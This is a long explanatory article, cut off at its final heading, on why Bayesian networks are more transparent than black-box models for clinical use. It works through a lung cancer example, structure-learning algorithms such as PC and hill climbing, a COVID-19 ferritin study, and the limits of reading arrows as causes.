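# Why Bayesian networks are more transparent than black-box machine learning, and why that matters for clinical adoption

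## What is a Bayesian network, and what is a black box?

A Bayesian network is a statistical model made up of a diagram and a set of probability tables. The diagram shows variables, such as a disease, its causes and its symptoms, with arrows between them. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables with arrows pointing to it. After a doctor enters what she knows about a patient, software can use the tables to calculate the probabilities of the other variables. Researchers have built Bayesian networks for medicine since the early 1990s to help with diagnosis, prognosis and the choice of treatment.

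The case for using Bayesian networks in clinics rests on two points. First, a network's assumptions are explicit, so clinicians can dispute them. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that a person who disagrees with an output can challenge a particular variable or dependency. He is writing about networks that would supervise large language models in settings such as benefit claims, but the property belongs to networks in general. Second, clinicians adopt what they can check. The usual reason, given in *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), is that clinicians answer for their decisions and so have good grounds to distrust predictions they cannot understand. *Before the Clinic* (2025) quotes an intensive-care clinician who wanted "to know the equation to know what the weights are".

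Anyone can check by hand much of the claim that Bayesian networks are more transparent than black-box machine learning. The claim that this matters for clinical adoption is about how people behave, and the record so far counts somewhat against it. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare*, describe a large and fast-growing literature and "negligible clinical adoption".

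### A network with five variables

Korb and Nicholson, in their textbook *Bayesian Artificial Intelligence* (2010), introduce Bayesian networks with the example of a patient who is short of breath (dyspnoea) and fears he has lung cancer. His doctor knows that smoking and air pollution raise the risk of cancer, and that a chest X-ray can help detect it. The network has five nodes, one for each variable: Pollution, Smoker, Cancer, X-ray and Dyspnoea. Each variable takes one of two values.

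Korb and Nicholson place the arrows by asking what affects a patient's chance of having cancer. Pollution and smoking do, so an arrow runs from each of them to Cancer. Cancer affects the X-ray and the patient's breathing, so an arrow runs from Cancer to each of those. Each arrow runs from a variable called the parent to one called the child. No path of arrows may lead back to its start, and a diagram that obeys this rule is called a directed acyclic graph.

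Each node also needs its conditional probability table, the list of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, who call the example a toy scenario, print all five:

| Variable | Parents | Probability | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution is high | none | 0.10 | 1 |
| Patient smokes | none | 0.30 | 1 |
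| Patient has cancer | Pollution, Smoker | high pollution, smoker: 0.05; high pollution, non-smoker: 0.02; low pollution, smoker: 0.03; low pollution, non-smoker: 0.001 | 4 |
| X-ray is positive | Cancer | with cancer: 0.90; without: 0.20 | 2 |
| Patient has dyspnoea | Cancer | with cancer: 0.65; without: 0.30 | 2 |

The last column counts only one number for each pair of alternatives, because the other follows by subtraction. For example, if 30% of patients smoke, 70% do not.

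The graph and the tables together fix the probability of every possible kind of patient. The rule is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The upright bar means "given". For a smoker with low exposure to pollution who has cancer, a positive X-ray and dyspnoea, the product is 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.03 × 0.90 × 0.65, or about 0.0047. Under the model, we would therefore expect about 47 such patients in 10,000.

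This factorisation shortens a rule that holds for any set of variables. If the variables are put in some order, the probability of a whole combination equals the product of each variable's probability given all the variables before it. In the order of the table, that takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 numbers, since each further two-valued variable doubles the cases to cover. A network conditions each variable only on its parents, which reduces the count to 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10, the figure that Arora and Hazan (2016) give their Princeton students in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Part 2*. The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. ALARM, an early network for monitoring patients under anaesthesia, has 37 variables and 509 free numbers, according to bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*, a public collection of reference networks. A full table for 37 variables would need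 more than 137 billion numbers, even if each variable had only two values.

Those savings depend on assumptions. The X-ray table has no entries for smoking or pollution because the model's builders assumed that neither changes the probability of each X-ray result once the doctor knows whether the patient has cancer. This assumption is called a conditional independence, and every arrow missing from the graph implies at least one.

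Before the doctor has found out anything, the probability of cancer is about 1.2%. This is calculated by multiplying the probability of each of the four combinations of pollution and smoking by its risk of cancer, then adding the results, which gives 0.0015 + 0.0014 + 0.0081 + 0.0006 = 0.0116.

Now suppose the X-ray is positive. Among 10,000 patients, the model predicts that 116 have cancer and that 105 of those have a positive X-ray. Of the 9,884 without cancer, a fifth, or 1,977, also have a positive X-ray. So 105 of the 2,082 patients with positive X-rays have cancer, about 5.0%. This revision from 1.2% to 5.0% is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of evidence. The revised figure is called the posterior probability.

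A radiologist who saw this calculation might object that 0.20 is too high, since it means that one in five patients without cancer has a positive X-ray. If she thinks the right figure is 0.05, she can put it in the table and redo the calculation, and the same patient's probability of cancer becomes 17.5%. She then knows which number is in dispute and how much it changes the result, and a study of X-rays in people without cancer could settle the disagreement.

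A clinician who knows about lungs can check the arrows in the same way, without training in statistics. The doctor in the textbook example also knows that smoking raises the chance of bronchitis and that bronchitis causes breathlessness, but the network has no node for bronchitis and no arrow from Smoker to Dyspnoea. It therefore gives smokers and non-smokers without cancer the same 30% chance of being short of breath, which few chest physicians would accept. Korb and Nicholson themselves point out that their five-node network cannot give a probability of bronchitis or tuberculosis and does not distinguish between heavy and light smokers.

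### Where the method came from

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out the method in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. In *Bayesian Networks* (2011), Pearl traces its origins to the late 1970s and the problem of how readers combine what they expect a text to mean with what they see on the page. The expert systems of the time, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, used if-then rules and handled such two-way inference badly. In *Engines of Evidence* (2016), Pearl recalls the change as a decision to model the domain instead of the procedures people apply to it. An expert would enter local pieces of knowledge about a disease and its manifestations, and the computer would combine them as evidence arrived.

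Researchers had already tried applying Bayes' theorem to larger medical problems, mostly without success, because the calculations were too demanding for the computers available. Kyrimi and colleagues attribute the revival of this approach to efficient algorithms and faster machines. The statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published one of those algorithms in 1988. They illustrated it with the example of a breathless patient at a chest clinic, and the lung cancer network above is a simplified version of their network.

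According to Lucas's *Bayesian Networks in Medicine*, these networks attracted medical researchers partly because doctors already think about illness in terms of causes and effects, and the arrows can usually follow that thinking. Builders can also combine knowledge from specialists, the literature and patient records, and one network can serve several purposes. Lucas worked with infectious disease specialists to build a network for pneumonia in intensive-care patients on mechanical ventilators. Its arrows lead from the bacteria that colonise a patient's airways to pneumonia, and from pneumonia to fever and other signs. Doctors can use it to judge whether a patient has pneumonia, which organism is the likely cause and, with some additions, which antibiotics to prescribe. Lucas acknowledged the effort this took and warned that the graphs look easier to understand than they are.

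### Two kinds of black box

Bayesian networks are usually contrasted with black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for a model that is too complicated for any human to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

A random forest is a good example of a complex model. It combines hundreds of decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the patient that ends in a prediction. Anyone can read a small tree. The algorithm grows each tree on a different random sample of patients, considers only a random selection of the variables at each question, and then averages the trees' results. Averaging usually improves the predictions, but it means that no single path of questions explains the final answer.

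A neural network multiplies the patient's findings by a set of weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple curve and feeds the results into another layer that does the same. Deep learning stacks many such layers, and Rudin attributes its opacity to this recursion. In *Model Transparency*, Papantonis and Belle class both neural networks and random forests as black boxes, and rank Bayesian networks among the most transparent models.

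The 0.20 in the lung cancer network is the rate of positive X-rays among people without cancer, which a radiologist can judge. A single weight in a neural network does not correspond to anything a clinician could judge, even though anyone who has the file can print it. Using probabilities does not by itself make a model transparent. Papantonis and Belle discuss tractable probabilistic models, close relatives of Bayesian networks whose designers rearranged the calculations for speed. A reader can no longer inspect the relationships between variables in these models, and Papantonis and Belle count them as black boxes in effect.

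A simple model can also be a black box if its owner keeps it secret. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin suspects that its formula is not complicated, and reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. But outsiders cannot see the formula and may not be able to run test cases. If a complicated model is public, an analyst at least knows which variables it uses. Secrecy can also encourage complexity, because competitors could easily reconstruct a simple secret formula, which gives its owner a reason to complicate it.

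A Bayesian network can be a black box in either of these ways. A company could sell one and keep its probability tables secret, but size is the more common problem. PATHFINDER, an early network for diagnosing lymph node diseases, has 109 variables and 72,079 free parameters in bnlearn's list. MUNIN, for nerve and muscle disorders, has 1,041 variables and 80,592 parameters. A specialist can still look up any one entry and dispute it, which a neural network doesn't allow, but no one will read them all. Rudin treats transparency as a spectrum and cites the old psychological finding that people can keep about seven things in mind at once. The lung cancer network has only five variables, which is partly why it appears in textbooks, and it makes the method look a little more transparent than it is for larger networks.

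### Structure, reasoning and the source of the numbers

The word "transparent" doesn't specify what a person can see. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) argues that how much transparency clinicians need, what kind, and for whom are empirical questions whose answers depend on the setting. For a Bayesian network, it helps to distinguish three objects.

A Bayesian network's structure is its set of variables and the arrows between them. A specialist who reads it can tell what the builders considered and what they left out. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014), following a classification by Carmen Lacave and Francisco Díez, says the aim of explaining a model in this sense is to let experts or users examine and even update its knowledge. Bayesian networks are strongest at this kind of explanation, which is what most of their advocates have in mind when they call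 the networks transparent.

A doctor wants to know why a particular patient's chance of cancer is 5% and which findings changed it, but the graph alone does not show this. Someone may quickly understand all four arrows of the lung cancer network and still be surprised that a positive X-ray leaves the chance of cancer at only 5%. The figure is low because the disease is rare and there are many false positives, and a reader needs either arithmetic or a separate explanation to see this. Derks and de Waal (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, concede that the inner workings of these models are complicated to most end users, and that correct results can look counter-intuitive or wrong. A black box has no readable reasoning, so its users turn to post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the output afterwards.

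A probability table also does not show where its numbers came from. A figure of 0.20 could come from ten thousand X-rays, one radiologist's memory or a textbook author who needed an example. Kyrimi and colleagues illustrate their review with a small network about smoking, lung cancer and X-rays, in which the probability of lung cancer is 6.4% overall and 10% for a smoker. The corresponding figures from the tables above are 1.2% and 3.2%. Both networks have the same arrows from smoking to cancer and from cancer to the X-ray, so a reader who checked only the graphs would not see that a smoker's risk is about three times as high in one as in the other.

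Builders can take both the arrows and the probabilities from patient data, from experts and published studies, or from a mixture. Specialists have proved able to draw a graph, but getting them to supply hundreds of probabilities is much harder. Druzdzel and van der Gaag (2000) subtitled their editorial on the subject, *Building probabilistic networks*, "Where do the numbers come from?" In one common compromise, experts draw the arrows and builders estimate the probabilities from records, as *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) does.

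The source of the graph affects what a clinician can check. *Integrating Knowledge Graphs and Bayesian Networks* (2025) compared two networks. The first used a graph that an algorithm had learned from hospital records, while the second took its graph from established medical knowledge and its probabilities from the records. The first predicted better on those records, but its arrows did not match what doctors know about the diseases. This fault was found because the arrows could be read. If the records themselves had been skewed, for example because the hospital saw unusually sick patients, the probability tables of both networks would have been skewed too, and a clinician would have had to ask where the data came from to discover the problem.

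## How does a Bayesian network remove edges that pairwise correlations suggest?

A common way to turn patient data into a diagram is to calculate the correlation between every pair of variables and join the pairs whose correlation is large enough. This is quick, but the diagram usually has too many edges, because two findings with the same cause correlate even if neither affects the other. *A Scale-Free Structure Prior for Graphical Models with Applications in Functional Genomics* calls such diagrams "bound to be misleading" when researchers use them to find out which genes regulate which. A Bayesian network joins two variables only if they stay associated after accounting for other variables.

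### Fever, CRP and infection

Suppose that a fifth of the patients on a ward have an infection. Fever occurs in 80% of the infected patients and 10% of the others. C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation in the blood, is high in 90% of the infected patients and 20% of the others. Suppose also that infection is the only connection between the two findings. The figures are hypothetical, but they give the following counts for 1,000 patients:

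| Patients | Number | With raised CRP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with fever | 240 | 160 | 67% |
| All without fever | 760 | 180 | 24% |
| Infected, with fever | 160 | 144 | 90% |
| Infected, without fever | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Not infected, with fever | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Not infected, without fever | 720 | 144 | 20% |

Patients with fever are nearly three times as likely as the rest to have raised CRP, and the correlation between the two findings is about 0.39. But among infected patients, fever makes no difference to CRP, and it makes none among uninfected patients either. A doctor who already knows whether a patient is infected learns nothing about the CRP result from the thermometer. Fever and CRP are conditionally independent given infection, which means that

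P(fever and raised CRP | infection status) = P(fever | infection status) × P(raised CRP | infection status)

A correlation map of these three variables has three edges: infection–fever (0.66), infection–CRP (0.59) and fever–CRP (0.39). The Bayesian network has only two, arrows from infection to fever and from infection to CRP. It leaves out the fever–CRP edge because that association disappears once infection is taken into account.

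Partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two variables after adjusting for a third, gives the same answer. For fever (F), CRP (C) and infection (I), the formula is

r(F,C | I) = [r(F,C) − r(F,I) × r(C,I)] / √[(1 − r(F,I)²)(1 − r(C,I)²)]

Here 0.66 × 0.59 is 0.39, so the numerator is zero. The correlation between fever and CRP comes entirely from their separate correlations with infection.

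Raising the threshold for drawing an edge in a correlation map doesn't separate spurious edges from direct ones, because an indirect association can be stronger than a direct one. In the lung cancer network of the previous section, pollution directly causes cancer, but their correlation is only about 0.05. Any threshold high enough to remove the fever–CRP edge would also remove the pollution–cancer edge.

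Leaving out the third edge loses no information, because the network still represents the association between fever and high CRP through their common cause, infection. If the doctor enters only a fever, the network raises the probability of infection from 20% to 67%, which raises the probability of a high CRP from 34% to 67%, the figure in the first row of the table.

The difference in edges grows with the number of findings. If one infection causes ten findings, all 55 pairs of the eleven variables are correlated, so the correlation map has 55 edges, while the network has ten. A clinician checking the map would have to assess 45 links that have no mechanism of their own, such as a link between fever and a fast pulse that exists only because infection causes both. In the network, she can check each arrow by asking whether infection causes that finding and how often.

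### Chains, common causes and colliders

Three variables joined by two arrows can form three patterns, and the lung cancer network contains all of them.

In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. For example, smoking affects cancer, and cancer affects the X-ray. The first and third variables are associated until the doctor knows the second, so the X-ray table needs no entries for smoking.

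When two effects share a cause, the network has an arrow from the cause to each effect, as from infection to fever and CRP. Cancer, for example, can cause both a positive X-ray and breathlessness. These two effects are associated until the doctor knows whether the patient has cancer, and then the association disappears.

The rule is reversed for a collider, a variable with arrows arriving from two others. Pollution and Smoking both point to Cancer. They are independent in the whole population, because 30% of people smoke whether or not the air around them is polluted. Among patients with cancer, 93% of those with low exposure to pollution smoke, against 52% of those with high exposure. If a patient had low exposure, her cancer probably has another cause, and smoking is the only other one in the model. High exposure would help explain the cancer, so a patient who had it is less likely to smoke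 than one who did not.

In a larger graph, two variables may be connected by many paths that mix these patterns. The rule for such cases is d-separation, which Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, define in terms of blocked paths. A path is any sequence of edges from one variable to another, whichever way the arrows point. A set of known variables blocks a path in either of two cases:

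- the path passes through a variable in the set that is not a collider on that path;
- the path passes through a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in the set.

A set of variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them. The two are then conditionally independent given that set, whatever numbers the probability tables contain. Observing a variable downstream of a collider also links the collider's causes, because it gives indirect evidence about the collider. In the lung cancer network, a positive X-ray makes pollution and smoking slightly dependent even if nobody has confirmed cancer.

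D-separation does not depend on the probabilities in the network, so a clinician can use it to check a graph against her experience before anyone has filled in the tables. In the lung cancer graph, she could find the missing link between smoking and breathlessness this way.

### Why adjusting for everything is no substitute

Pairwise correlations ignore other variables. One way to correct this is to adjust every pair for all the other variables at once and join the pairs that are still associated, which produces an undirected graph of conditional dependence. Psychologists often use a version of this graph, the partial correlation network, to study how symptoms are related. The method deals correctly with fever and CRP, but it fails when there are colliders.

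Suppose that 10% of patients have a gallstone blocking the bile duct, 10% have hepatitis, and the two conditions are independent. Suppose also that either condition always causes jaundice and that nothing else does. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have a gallstone, 100 have hepatitis and 10 have both, so 190 have jaundice. A jaundiced patient's probability of having a gallstone is 100/190, or 53%. If a blood test then shows hepatitis, the probability falls back to 10%, because only 10 of the 100 patients with hepatitis also have a gallstone. The jaundice no longer gives any reason to suspect a gallstone.

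The correlation between gallstones and hepatitis is zero in this population, but the partial correlation after adjusting for jaundice is −0.9. An undirected graph of conditional dependence therefore has a strong negative edge between two unrelated diseases. The Bayesian network has an arrow from each disease to Jaundice and none between them.

The extra edge is useful for prediction. In jaundiced patients, hepatitis results help to predict gallstones, and an undirected graph of this kind joins each variable to exactly the others that help to predict it, which are called its Markov blanket. But it is wrong to read the edge as a direct link and conclude, for example, that hepatitis protects people from gallstones.

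The lung cancer network has ten pairs of variables. With enough data, a correlation map would join nine of them, a graph that adjusted each pair for all the other variables would join five, and the Bayesian network joins four. The correlation map leaves out only the edge between pollution and smoking, which is also the only spurious edge in the adjusted graph.

Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, state that two variables share an edge in the directed graph if and only if they remain dependent given every subset of the other variables. A correlation map tests dependence with none of the other variables held fixed, and the undirected graph tests it with all of them held fixed. Both should therefore contain all the Bayesian network's edges, usually with some others. The result assumes faithfulness, meaning that the data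 contain no independencies except those the graph implies. Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026), in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, note that this assumption can fail when, for example, two effects cancel out and a cause and its effect look unrelated.

Real data follow this pattern only roughly. In *A Bayesian network analysis of posttraumatic stress disorder symptoms*, McNally, Heeren and Robinaugh (2017) fitted a partial correlation network and a Bayesian network to 17 symptoms in 165 adults who reported sexual abuse in childhood. Of the 136 pairs of symptoms, the partial correlation network joined 72 and the Bayesian network joined 31, all of which were among the 72. The 31 shared edges had an average weight of 0.20, while the other 41 averaged 0.03 and included both positive and negative links. Conditioning on a symptom with two causes could produce the weak negative links,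 but so could chance in a sample of this size. McNally and colleagues concluded that the two methods gave broadly similar results for the most important edges. The Bayesian network was easier to read mainly because it left out weak edges, which few clinicians would have acted on anyway.

Similar evidence comes from genetics. *Gene network reconstruction from microarray data* cites an earlier comparison in which Bayesian networks and undirected graphs gave quite similar results on observed gene activity. The paper used the undirected method because it was much faster to compute.

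Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Patterns of Symptom and Functional Burden Associated with Tofacitinib and Upadacitinib*, found much less agreement. Using side-effect reports for two arthritis drugs, they compared a Bayesian network for each drug with three kinds of co-occurrence map. In the upadacitinib network, 55 of the 100 edges were in none of the maps, as were 33 of the 160 edges in the tofacitinib network. In theory there should be no such edges. They probably appear because each method has its own cut-off for weak associations, and one of the maps records only events that occur together more often than expected. So a network learned from real data is not simply a correlation map with the spurious edges removed, and some of the differences between the two come from software settings.

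### How an algorithm finds the graph

An expert can draw arrows from medical knowledge, but for dozens of laboratory tests there may be no expert who knows how they all relate. Structure learning finds the graph from data. One of the oldest methods is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Glymour and colleagues demonstrate it on four variables. For the lung cancer network, with enough data to make every test correct, it would work like this:

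1. Join every pair of variables. Five variables give ten edges.
2. Test each pair for independence without adjusting for anything, and delete the edge if the two are independent. This deletes Pollution–Smoker and leaves nine edges.
3. Test each remaining pair again, adjusting for one variable that is still joined to either of them. Adjusting for Cancer deletes five edges: Pollution–X-ray, Pollution–Dyspnoea, Smoker–X-ray, Smoker–Dyspnoea and X-ray–Dyspnoea. Four are left.
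4. Adjust for two neighbouring variables at a time, then three, until no variable has enough neighbours to continue. Here no more edges disappear.
5. Look for colliders. Pollution and Smoker are both joined to Cancer but not to each other, and the algorithm separated them without adjusting for Cancer. Cancer must therefore be a collider, so both edges point to it.
6. Orient any other edge that can point only one way. If X-ray pointed to Cancer, Cancer would be a collider between X-ray and Pollution, and adjusting for Cancer would not have separated them. The arrow must run from Cancer to X-ray, and for the same reason from Cancer to Dyspnoea.

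The algorithm recovers all four arrows without any medical knowledge, but it can't always determine every arrow's direction. In the example of infection, fever and CRP, it would delete the correct edge but leave the other two without arrowheads because there is no collider.

The order of the tests makes the method practical. Checking one pair in a set of 70 variables against every subset of the other 68 would take 2⁶⁸ tests, or about 300 billion billion. The PC algorithm adjusts only for variables that are still neighbours, and most edges disappear early if the true graph has few of them. Dumbre, Jiao and Granmo (2025) note in *Scalable Bayesian Network Structure Learning Using Tsetlin Machine* that the number of tests can still grow exponentially, and that the original version can give different graphs depending on the order in which it takes the variables. PC-Stable, introduced in *Order-independent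 constraint-based causal structure learning* (2012), avoids this order dependence by waiting until the end of each round to delete edges.

With real data, the algorithm has to decide whether a small association is different from zero. For measurements that follow a normal distribution, Kalisch and Bühlmann use the partial correlation r and keep the edge if

√(n − k − 3) × ½ |ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]| > 1.96

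where n is the number of patients, k is the number of variables adjusted for, and 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level. With 1,000 patients and one adjusting variable, the algorithm deletes edges whose partial correlation is below about 0.06. With 100 patients, the cut-off is about 0.20.

*Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling* (2016) explains that the algorithm deletes an edge whenever a test fails to reject independence. An edge may therefore be missing only because there were too few patients. With 500 patients, the algorithm would usually delete the arrow from Pollution to Cancer, which is real in that model but weak.

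The other main approach, score-based search, scores possible graphs and looks for the best one. There are too many graphs to try them all. Five variables allow 29,281 directed acyclic graphs, and ten allow more than four billion billion. A common shortcut, hill climbing, starts with some graph and repeatedly adds, removes or reverses one arrow, choosing whichever change improves the score most, until no such change helps.

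The score rises as a graph fits the data better and falls with each free number in the graph's tables. Without this penalty, the search would keep almost every arrow, since an extra arrow never makes the fit worse. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) subtracts 1 from the log-likelihood, the usual measure of fit, for each free number. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of patients for each one, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 patients.

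The choice of penalty strongly affects how often a search accepts spurious edges. Suppose a search has already found the arrows from Infection to Fever and to CRP, and now considers adding one from Fever to CRP. The new arrow would add two free parameters to the CRP table and could improve the fit only by chance. AIC would accept this false arrow about 14% of the time in a large sample, while BIC would accept it about 0.1% of the time with 1,000 patients.

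Kalisch and Bühlmann compared the PC algorithm with two methods that search for the graph with the best BIC score, using simulated data for which they knew the true graph. The score-based methods found many of the true edges but also many false ones. About 91% of the edges the PC algorithm found were correct, a much higher share than for either score-based method. Kalisch and Bühlmann argued that a smaller set of reliable edges is better when data are scarce.

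### wiseR and the case against pairwise networks

Tavpritesh Sethi, a physician and computational biologist in Delhi, told a conference at Georgetown University in September 2019 that networks are the most intuitive way to represent data but that their reliance on pairwise decisions limits their use, according to Kurnat-Thoma, Baranova and colleagues (2020) in *Recent Advances in Systems and Network Medicine*. His group explains the reasoning in the tutorial for its software, *wiseR* (Maheshwari, Pahwa and Sethi, 2021). A Bayesian network is a single model fitted to all the variables together. Maheshwari and colleagues argue that this makes false edges less likely, since the graph must fit the data as a whole as well as each part of it. They add that adoption requires feedback between clinicians and the model, which is possible when clinicians can read the model's structure.

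The reasoning is sound for indirect associations like the one between fever and CRP. But Maheshwari and colleagues do not measure how many false edges a joint model avoids, and that number depends on the sample and the penalty as well as the type of model. Their tutorial also recommends looking at a correlation map first, and the software can use the map as a starting point for the search.

wiseR is a free program that runs in a web browser and is meant for people who do not write code. A user uploads a table of patient data, and the program divides continuous measurements into ranges. It can then draw an association map or learn a Bayesian network by any of several methods, including hill climbing and the PC algorithm. To see which edges are stable, it can learn many networks from random resamples of the data and keep the edges that appear often enough. The user can then enter a finding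 and see how the other probabilities change, or publish the network as an interactive dashboard. It also has a tool for choosing between actions, for which Maheshwari and Sethi give the example of finding the combination most likely to prevent sepsis in intensive care.

An expert can also correct the graph. In the tutorial's example, the user can delete or reverse an arrow from smoking to a person's sex, because smoking cannot change someone's sex. Users can rule out such arrows in advance, too. In a demonstration on COVID-19 data, Maheshwari and colleagues prohibited arrows from measurements of the illness to facts about the patient that predated the illness.

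### Ferritin and deaths from COVID-19 in Delhi

*COVID-19 Risk Stratification and Mortality Prediction in Hospitalized Indian Patients* (Alle, Kanakan and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which Sethi and colleagues used wiseR. The study covered 544 patients with COVID-19 admitted to a group of private hospitals in New Delhi between June and October 2020, 61 of whom died. The researchers had good reason to want models based on Indian patients. A neural network that predicted deaths in Wuhan with 96.5% accuracy was right only 58% of the time on the Delhi data, mostly because it predicted death for patients who survived.

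The data covered 70 variables: 43 laboratory results, 11 groups of other illnesses, and various clinical measurements and COVID-19 test results. These variables form 2,415 pairs. Even if no two variables were related, about 120 pairs would show a correlation at the 5% significance level by chance.

Alle and colleagues learned 11 Bayesian networks by hill climbing with the AIC score, each from a different random resample of the data. They kept an arrow if it appeared in the same direction in at least six of the 11, then calculated the probabilities in the combined network. From this network, they called the level of ferritin, an iron-storing protein that rises in the blood with inflammation, the most important predictor of death apart from the severity of the illness. They also reported that high vitamin D was associated with a longer time to discharge or death, independently of severity,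 although they wrote in the abstract that vitamin D influenced severity.

Alle and colleagues also ranked the variables with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting, ranked first for predicting death, and ferritin ranked second. Such a ranking doesn't show whether D-dimer would still matter once a doctor knew the ferritin level, or whether the two carry much the same information. A Bayesian network can show this, which they gave as a reason for using one. Ferritin came near the top by both methods and in earlier studies of British patients, which makes it more believable that high ferritin is a warning sign.

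There is less reason to trust the graph itself. AIC tends to keep spurious edges, as the fever example shows, and wiseR's tutorial recommends BIC. Resampling removes arrows that depend on a few patients, but not those that reflect an accidental association that is strong in the original data. For their other models, the researchers treated 15,648 sets of test results as separate cases, although some patients had more than a hundred sets. If they learned the networks from the same table, one patient's repeated tests would have counted as independent evidence and made some arrows look better supported than they were.

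The link between severity and death is partly a matter of definition. The researchers classed everyone who died as severely ill, so the mild group could not include any deaths, and no algorithm could have removed the edge between severity and death. This also affects the finding that ferritin is important "other than clinical severity", because the measure of severity already includes death.

The size of the effect is also unclear. Alle and colleagues report "a 75% increase in probabilistic influence for death" when ferritin was high. Overall, 11% of patients died. From that baseline, a relative increase of 75% would give a risk of about 20%, but an increase of 75 percentage points would give 86%, and a doctor would treat patients with these two risks very differently.

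Lowering a patient's ferritin might not help, even though the researchers presented the network as a way to find "actionable" influences. Severe inflammation could both raise ferritin and kill the patient, and the blood tests in the data only partly measure inflammation. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026) shows that structure learning can add an edge between two variables that share an unmeasured cause, and that more data make this more likely because a weaker correlation is then enough to justify the edge.

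## When does the graph itself mislead?

A clinician can read every arrow in a Bayesian network correctly and still learn something false from it. The graph shows what the model assumes, but those assumptions may be wrong if the builders measured the wrong variables or studied too few or unrepresentative patients. The diagram may show no sign of these mistakes.

### Arrows that data cannot orient

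In the example of infection, fever and CRP, the true arrows run from infection to each of the two findings. Reversing the fever arrow gives a graph in which fever leads to infection and infection leads to a raised CRP. Its new tables come from the same 1,000 patients, of whom 24% have a fever. Of the patients with a fever, 66.7% are infected, against 5.3% of those without. Under the reversed graph, the probability that a patient has infection, fever and a raised CRP is 0.24 × 0.667 × 0.90, or 0.144. The original graph gives 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.90, which is also 0.144, and the probabilities of the other seven combinations match too. A chain from CRP through infection to fever fits equally well. Each of the three graphs needs five numbers, so they have the same AIC and BIC scores, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

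Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent because they imply the same conditional independencies. Two directed acyclic graphs are equivalent if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders whose parents are not joined by an edge. Pointing the arrows from fever and CRP into infection would imply that fever and CRP are unrelated across the whole ward, which the data rule out. The remaining orientations are equivalent, so the PC algorithm leaves both edges in this example undirected.

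A doctor who wants a diagnosis can use any of the three equivalent graphs, since they give the same posterior probabilities. The direction of the arrows matters once she considers treatment. Suppose a drug such as paracetamol removes every patient's fever. In the true graph, P(infection | do(no fever)) is 20%, where "do" means that someone sets the value rather than observes it. In the chain that starts with fever, it is 5.3%, which wrongly implies that removing the fever cures most infections.

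So an arrow can mean "causes" only if something beyond the observed associations supports it. *Contribution of Structure Learning Algorithms in Social Epidemiology* calls a learned arrow without such support "informational", because its direction reflects only how one variable informs about another. In *Federated causal discovery in medicine*, Rocchi, Scutari and colleagues (2026) require three things for a causal reading: correct measurement, faithfulness, and data that include every common cause of the measured variables. The builders also have to know how patients entered the data.

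Time order can settle the directions that remain open, since a birth cannot affect the pregnancy that preceded it. Experiments can too, but few networks have them. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), only one of the standard networks for testing algorithms, a network of 11 signalling proteins, comes with experimental data. Other methods assume a mathematical form for each effect, and their arrows are reliable only if that assumption holds.

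### Hidden causes

If the ward's records did not include infection, an algorithm could not adjust for it and would draw an edge between fever and CRP. A doctor would notice at once that infection was missing, but she might not notice a missing common cause of less familiar variables, such as ferritin and death from COVID-19.

One remedy is a graph that marks where a hidden cause may lie. The fast causal inference (FCI) algorithm, which extends the PC algorithm to data that may lack some common causes, does this with marks at the ends of each edge. An arrowhead at a variable means that this variable does not cause the one at the other end, a tail means that it does, and a circle means that the data do not determine which. An edge with arrowheads at both ends therefore joins two variables that share a hidden cause.

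With only fever and CRP, FCI would put a circle at each end of the edge between them. Suppose the records also list two drugs unrelated to infection, paracetamol taken for back pain, which lowers temperature, and statins, which lower CRP. Paracetamol is then associated with fever but not with CRP, so fever must be a collider between paracetamol and CRP, and the fever–CRP edge gets an arrowhead at fever. By the same reasoning, the edge gets an arrowhead at CRP because of statins. Arrowheads at both ends mean that fever and CRP share a cause that nobody recorded.

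Many pairs of clinical variables have no such helpers, so their circles remain. *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research*, a review of the field, calls graphs of this kind a partial solution and unmeasured confounding a fundamental problem. These graphs are also harder to read than graphs with only ordinary arrows, which reduces the advantage a Bayesian network was supposed to have.

### Selected patients

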